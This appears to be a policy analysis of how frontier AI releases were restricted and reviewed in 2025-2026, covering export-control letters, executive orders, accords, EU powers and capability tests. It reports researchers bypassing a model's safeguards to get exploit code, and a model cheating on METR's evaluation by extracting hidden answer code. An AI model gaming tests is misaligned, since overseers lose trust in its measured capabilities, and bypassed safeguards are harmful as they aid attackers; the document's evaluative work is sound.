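Developers can also withdraw access for reasons that outsiders cannot easily distinguish from rivalry. On 14 August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, giving the longest notice its contract allowed, and would provide no new models before then.

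OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. These are real grounds for distrust, but SpaceX competes with OpenAI and Musk had sued OpenAI, so a neutral reviewer would have wanted to see the evidence.

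The cut-off would have restricted access less than it seemed to. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI aimed the measure at Cursor, an intermediary it distrusted, and nearly all of Cursor's users could still have used the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through cloud companies such as Microsoft.

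When 12 November came, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and opened Astra to more of its developers and business customers. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI said it had also improved its own safeguards.

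The November date gave OpenAI leverage because access would end unless it agreed otherwise, but OpenAI could move the date whenever it liked. The new protections may have addressed its concerns. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculates that OpenAI may also have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. Neither company has published the financial terms or explained how the protections work, so a developer who depends on Grok Build can't tell what would make OpenAI threaten to cut off access again.

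## Observation: government consent and outside review of AI models

A developer can abandon tiers it sets itself, so a restraint binds it only if someone outside the company can refuse a release. The US government first claimed such a power over model weights in January 2025 and gave it up four months later, before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it used a different power, and two of Anthropic's models were off the market for almost three weeks.

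### The weights rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian technology for the Commerce Department, announced the first rule on 13 January 2025. It applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A company would have needed authorisation to send such a model's weights to a broad set of countries, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

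Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries got a form of advance consent. They could send their weights without a licence to any country that wasn't under an arms embargo. A company from elsewhere would have needed case-by-case consent.

The rule also exempted open-weight models, which people could already download, and any closed model less powerful than the best of them, even if the closed model's training had passed the compute threshold. The restraint would therefore have narrowed automatically as open models improved, much as an American satellite faces fewer rules once foreign companies sell similar pictures. Someone would still have had to decide whether a closed model was less powerful than the best open one.

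Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule because, it said, the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to publish a formal notice and a replacement later.

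The rule never operated, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. But it had a public threshold, written exemptions and a licensing procedure, and Commerce had none of these to apply when it became worried about a particular model thirteen months later.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version in May but postponed it, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has a single short section on the release of new models.

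That section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking.

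The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

Reports differ on what comes after those 30 days. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places them before developers release models "more broadly", which many readers will take to mean release to the public. The order places them before release to "other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order the same way.

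Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 September and uses the full period. On 1 October it can give the model to trusted partners such as power companies and banks. The order sets no interval between that step and public release, so the public could get the model the same day or a year later.

"Voluntary" means a developer doesn't have to ask whether its model qualifies, hand it over, or wait for the government's conclusions. The government can therefore have up to 30 days to review a model, but the developer doesn't need the government's consent. The order also rules out reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

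But that assurance covers only one section. Elsewhere the order leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that felt mistreated would have to rely on another law.

The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could go undetected if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

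The order would help people use an adaptation buffer more than a delay alone would. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. Funding is less certain, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funds for the 2027 financial year.

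### Eighteen days of controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and the company faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

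The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a way to defeat them across a wide range of tasks.

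The government's concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit, even its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

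If Anthropic is right, the bypass added very little to what attackers could already do. But the company was judging its own product, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted soon afterwards that the government had not published the order or its reasons.

Officials may also have had a better argument than the one Anthropic answered. If the government learned of one team's bypass within three days of launch, attackers with more time might find a broader one. In his letter, Lutnick named the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

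Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The annex named around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos models, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

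Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had the stronger safeguards. That makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of a hundred known users more than filters that anyone could try to defeat.

On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick announced that neither required a licence any longer, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

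Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for government tests, and quickly report serious bypasses. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce cited such commitments when it lifted the controls, and that it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

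These concessions resemble those a party with a consent right can extract through hold-up, although they concerned safety and Anthropic had already done similar work with the government for nearly two years. They went well beyond the bypass in dispute, since they included duties covering models Anthropic hadn't yet built. Anthropic accepted them to get back a product it had already released. It was losing business every day, and Commerce had no deadline for deciding.

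The case also revealed that developers and officials had no common way to tell a serious bypass from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
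- How easily can other people find or obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' technique would score low on the first two. An agreed scale could have given Commerce a threshold for acting and Anthropic a way to predict when Commerce would act. But companies shouldn't write the scale alone, because they have an interest in a high threshold.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. According to Just Security, Commerce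 has regularly sent private letters of this type to chip companies, but never one that applied to every foreigner.

The main legal difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 over the internet may not receive an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that they send a question and get an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet. Another difficulty is that the military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's order also applied to Canadians.

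Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation lets a foreign laboratory obtain part of the technology from a model's answers alone. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that computers run doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because distillation through thousands of accounts may be much easier than reconstructing a large program by hand.

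Export law fits model weights better than served access, since someone who receives the weights clearly receives the technology. But the rules exempt software that is already widely distributed, and the 2025 rule, since withdrawn, exempted open-weight models completely. The government's authority is therefore doubtful for served access and may end once somebody publishes the weights. In principle this gives developers a reason to publish, although few companies that depend on subscriptions would give away their best model to avoid a licence.

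Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later, so a court may find little left to decide. Commerce's general rules let companies appeal many BIS decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but the under secretary reports to Lutnick, who signed this letter.

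The under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). By comparison, the nuclear rules described earlier require the Energy Secretary to publish a finding before approving a partner's request to reprocess fuel. Members of Congress had already questioned the new use of export law six days after the order, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

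### GPT-5.6: consent by request

OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6, without a government order. It showed the model's capabilities to the government before launch, and the administration asked it to begin with a small group. On 26 June, the day Lutnick cleared the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a preview for about 20 partners. It released the model to the public on 9 July.

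It isn't entirely clear how much say the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Wingrove and Metz report that the government had approved them. Approval would give officials a consent right over each customer, rather than just a chance to raise concerns. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also describes the partners as vetted but doesn't make clear who made the final decision.

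| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, on a disputed reading | None stated, only a request |
| Evidence | A report by Amazon's researchers of a bypass | A preview of the model's capabilities |
| Who consented | The Commerce Department | The administration |
| Deadline | None | None, though OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks |
| If nobody acted | The licence requirement continued | No formal order prevented release |
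| Appeal | Possibly within Commerce; a customer went to court | No formal decision to appeal against |
| Wait for general access | 19 days after the shutdown | 13 days after the preview |

OpenAI didn't want the government to keep choosing its customers. According to Mayer Brown, the company called the limited launch a "short-term step" towards wider availability while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

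The objection is well founded, because a government may favour some companies over their competitors, just as a developer may. An excluded company may also be unable to find out whether OpenAI or the government turned it down.

On the other hand, officials may know better than OpenAI who needs the model most urgently, such as power companies that foreign hackers are already targeting. The government could share that information, or name essential services that a developer must give access to, without having the right to refuse other customers.

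### The unpublished framework and its trusted partners

The agencies finalised the framework under the executive order in August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal website Lawfare. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether a developer that joined could still share its models with other governments.

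The answer to the last question could affect the quality of the review. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. If the American framework prevented developers from giving foreign governments early access, the review would lose some experienced testers, and allied countries would lose time to prepare.

The choice of trusted partners is open to dispute because the government has published no criteria for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. A water company that the government turns down can't tell whether to improve its security, supply another document or give up. Anthropic's own access tiers have faults, but applicants at least know what they have to prove.

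The federation's other complaint concerns the NSA, whose director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it. If the test is badly designed, nobody outside the agencies can notice. A test that was too easy for models to meet would delay many harmless ones, while a test that was too hard would let dangerous ones through.

It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for partners based on what they do. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have staff and secure buildings for classified work. But several depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to find technical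 mistakes than to resist political pressure.

### Is this licensing?

Conner's title calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning developers need permission in practice although no law requires it. The administration can answer that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, and that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within three weeks of being restricted.

Its security case is also serious, and Mayer Brown accepts that publicly known facts support the worry about foreign military intelligence. Officials can't always publish their reasons before acting, because describing an unrepaired bypass would help anyone who wanted to use it.

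But the charge of de facto licensing is largely right for June. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to a limited launch, Commerce gave a rival developer at most a few hours' notice that hundreds of millions of users might lose a product. A developer that has just seen this happen will find it hard to refuse a polite government request.

The government also seems to have kept an informal say over access after the formal requirement ended. On the day Commerce lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could get Mythos 5.

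What happens now depends on how Commerce would respond if a developer skipped the voluntary review and released a model that the NSA would have covered, a case the framework seems designed to avoid. Another export letter would make the review mandatory in practice. If Commerce did nothing, a careless developer could reach the market before those that cooperated.

Some observers suspected that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is some evidence against this. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties. Without published criteria, nobody can check whether the administration treated Anthropic more strictly because its models were more dangerous.

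Developers might be better off with an official licence than an unofficial one, because an official licence could come with a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Despite its complaints, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require tests of some models before release, and notes that Congress may prefer to keep the voluntary approach.

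Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change that Commerce could make alone. The department could define the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of the export rules. An item normally stays in that category for one year unless BIS extends the period, so the control would resemble the expiring conditions on satellite licences. Officials face no similar pressure to reconsider a control that lasts "until further notice".

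### Auditors and assessors without a veto

The administration's next arrangement was the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitments are moral obligations that no court can enforce.

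On 3 December officials met the companies and set dates for carrying it out, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that detect models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
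| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord |

The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting by the scheduled date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the whole accord as nonbinding.

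None of these milestones requires a company to delay a model if its auditor finds a serious fault. The auditor could warn the board, which could stop the release, as any company's board can. But the auditor may want to keep its contract with the company, and the announced milestones don't specify what it may publish. Its findings would matter much more if it could report an unresolved fault to the government, particularly after what Commerce did in June.

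The dates create another problem, because a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that nobody outside the company had tested properly. Hiring an auditor by 31 December is easy to verify, so companies will probably do it. Outsiders will find it harder to see whether the auditor has had enough time and access to examine a model.

OpenAI also has agreements with four outside assessors. Several assessors are better than one if they test different things, because one team may find a fault that another misses. But assessors can stop a release only if the developer has promised to wait until they are satisfied. Without that promise, an adverse finding mainly makes releasing the model more embarrassing for the developer.

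Government testers have mostly been in the same position. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after their release, but didn't provide for public reports on the tests or include every leading developer. The agreements gave officials no right to hold models back, so in June they had to turn to export law, which Congress hadn't written for that purpose.

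### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The EU has a law written for this purpose, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for them began on 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model in Europe, but if the model meets the conditions for posing systemic risk, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

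The Commission can demand access to such a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It may do this if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. Where necessary, the Commission can then ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

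A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros. An adverse finding can therefore lead to a model's removal from the European market, though normally after people have started using it.

The Commission must tell the developer what it has found and hear its answer before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. This is closer to the lawful process Anthropic asked for than the letter it received was, but it will also be slower. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and accept binding promises to reduce the risk instead of restricting the model. If a served model were already helping attackers, they could do a lot of damage during several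 weeks of dialogue.

A European restriction also wouldn't stop the developer from serving the model elsewhere, so attackers outside the EU could still use it against European hospitals. The Commission's power is even weaker over models with open weights, because it could do little more than get the developer to remove its official download.

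## Controlled tests: what a review can learn before it decides

To use a power to restrict models well, a regulator needs evidence of which ones are safe to release more widely. Some of this evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers set a task for a model, or for people using it, and measure the result. Success is usually easier to interpret than failure. A model that fails may be harmless, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or an unrepresentative task.

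### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that involves industrial control systems. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

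AISI later received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. An agreement that refers only to "Mythos Preview" could therefore rely on test results from a weaker version than the one the developer releases. An agreement should identify the exact version and require new tests after any further training.

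But ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes in roughly a quarter of comparisons. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. Small samples can also make a dangerous model look harmless. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6 percent chance of failing all ten attempts.

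AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. They have no active defenders and lack common security tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulated networks may therefore be a fair stand-in for a small hospital with neglected security, but they are a poor one for a large bank.

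Alarms matter because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one success. In a real network, the first failure might alert the defenders and make the next four attempts much harder.

The test also understates the danger in one respect. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who paid for more computing could probably get better results.

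AISI also has a separate set of shorter hacking tasks. The six longest would each take experts more than eight hours, but Mythos Preview solved them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a reviewer can't use them to measure how much more capable the next model is. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences.

### Novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, reviewers mainly want to know how much a model helps a person who couldn't do the work alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters turned off.

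The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how to do these tasks, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

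The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 69 percent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A reviewer can still use the interval's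 upper limit, which suggests that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed.

Experts had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. A review that relied on these forecasts instead of the trial would have overestimated both how often novices succeed and how much AI helps them.

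But the trial is poor evidence about current models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The sessions ended on 22 August 2025, the paper came out almost six months later, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than two months after that.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, gives a more specific reason for doubt. It uses participants' notebooks to check the work of the 56 people in the AI group whom Hong and colleagues had counted as requesting the correct DNA pieces. Many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people assembled the DNA correctly, so the success rate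 at the manual stage may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent. The lower figure had made lack of manual skill seem to be the main obstacle.

Wrong advice from the models caused some of these failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This suggests that a new trial might show a larger effect, but it doesn't show how much larger, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work than the rest.

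### Tests at a desk

Novices benefited much more from AI in tests that didn't involve a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

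In this small study, ten people without a science background did the written tasks, and 47 with scientific and programming experience typically did one longer computing task each. Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from 2025, so newer models can't explain the difference between their results. Knowledge helps more with a written problem than with keeping cells alive, which also takes manual skill and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells.

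Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. The novices had not yet learned to get the best from the models, so even a careful human trial may underestimate how much the models could help someone who practises for longer.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, many of them Amazon employees, tested whether an Amazon model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They ran the test before the model's release. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, some wrote one without it, and some wrote one without it and then revised that plan with the model on another day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

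The researchers confirmed a meaningful improvement only for radiological attacks. An improved written plan may still fail in practice, so this result shows less than a laboratory trial could. But before judging the results, the researchers defined who counts as a non-expert, which attacks to cover and what improvement would matter, and other reviews should do the same.

Setting the rule in advance is especially important when a study makes many comparisons. A study that tests four types of weapon and two ways of using the model makes eight. If each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. A government that wants to restrict the model could then cite that result, while the developer could cite the other seven. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem by treating early signals as reasons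 for further testing, not as confirmed findings.

### When a model cheats on the test

Reviewers can also get very different results from the same data. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

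The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose an agreement required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below that limit if cheating counted as failure and far above it if cheating counted as success. METR usually counts it as failure, which makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. But finding a weakness in the test also takes skill that an attacker would value. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating avoids this choice, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative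 long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. After METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, only 31 of 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. That inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on evidence from the company under review.

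OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Before testing begins, the parties to any agreement that depends on outside tests should settle how to score cheating and what the testers may publish.

### When testers cannot rule out danger

OpenAI faced a similar problem with the model that became GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

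OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. The company treated the model as dangerous while it gathered better evidence.

Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of its ability to write attacks for known software flaws. Since it might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

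In this case the cautious reading was correct, but "cannot rule out" can describe anything from a 1 percent chance of danger to a 90 percent chance. Suppose reviewers think a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and their test detects two thirds of dangerous models without ever flagging a safe one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 8 percent, so the reviewers have learned a lot even though they still can't rule out danger.

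Whether 8 percent is low enough depends on the possible damage. In the earlier example, approval was worthwhile at any probability below 25 percent. If a dangerous model caused ten times as much damage, the probability would have to be below 2.5 percent. Reviewers should therefore give a range of probabilities along with the verdict, even if the range is wide.

A release rule also has to specify what happens after an inconclusive test. I think the answer should depend on whether the developer can undo the next step:

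- Publishing the weights should require a clear pass, so an inconclusive result should count as a failure.
- Served access for a small, vetted group could go ahead under monitoring, because the developer can withdraw it and real use may supply the missing evidence.
- Work inside the company could continue under the security rules for the more dangerous level, much as OpenAI did with Astra.

Each inconclusive result should also come with a plan for a test that would settle the question and a date for completing it. Otherwise a reviewer could block a model forever, because no finite test can prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Allowing release after an inconclusive result, on the other hand, would reward a developer for running weak tests.

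Even a clear finding of danger may not prevent release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical. OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after confirming that level. The company's framework allows such a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, so the decision depended largely on tests of the safeguards.

OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to trick them into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although filters and account monitoring might have caught some of those. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and decided what result was good enough. A joint review would at least need to let the other party choose some of the requests.

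### Safeguards after the weights are public

Reviewers of an open-weight release have to consider what users could do after altering the model. Toh and Jain's proposed test would show what users could do by retraining it, and broader tampering tests also cover other changes.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management (2026)* finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no results from tampering tests. It found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial retraining before release.

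The tests that researchers have run are also hard to compare, because they use different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a common set of tests, covering 21 open-weight models and nine ways of altering them. A shared set makes it harder for a developer to choose only the attacks its model withstands. If the set never changes, however, developers can build defenses that work against those nine attacks but few others.

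A pass applies only to the attacks the testers tried, at the level of effort they put in. Other users may combine methods or invent new ones later, while the published weights stay the same. An altered copy may also have dangerous skills that the original lacked.

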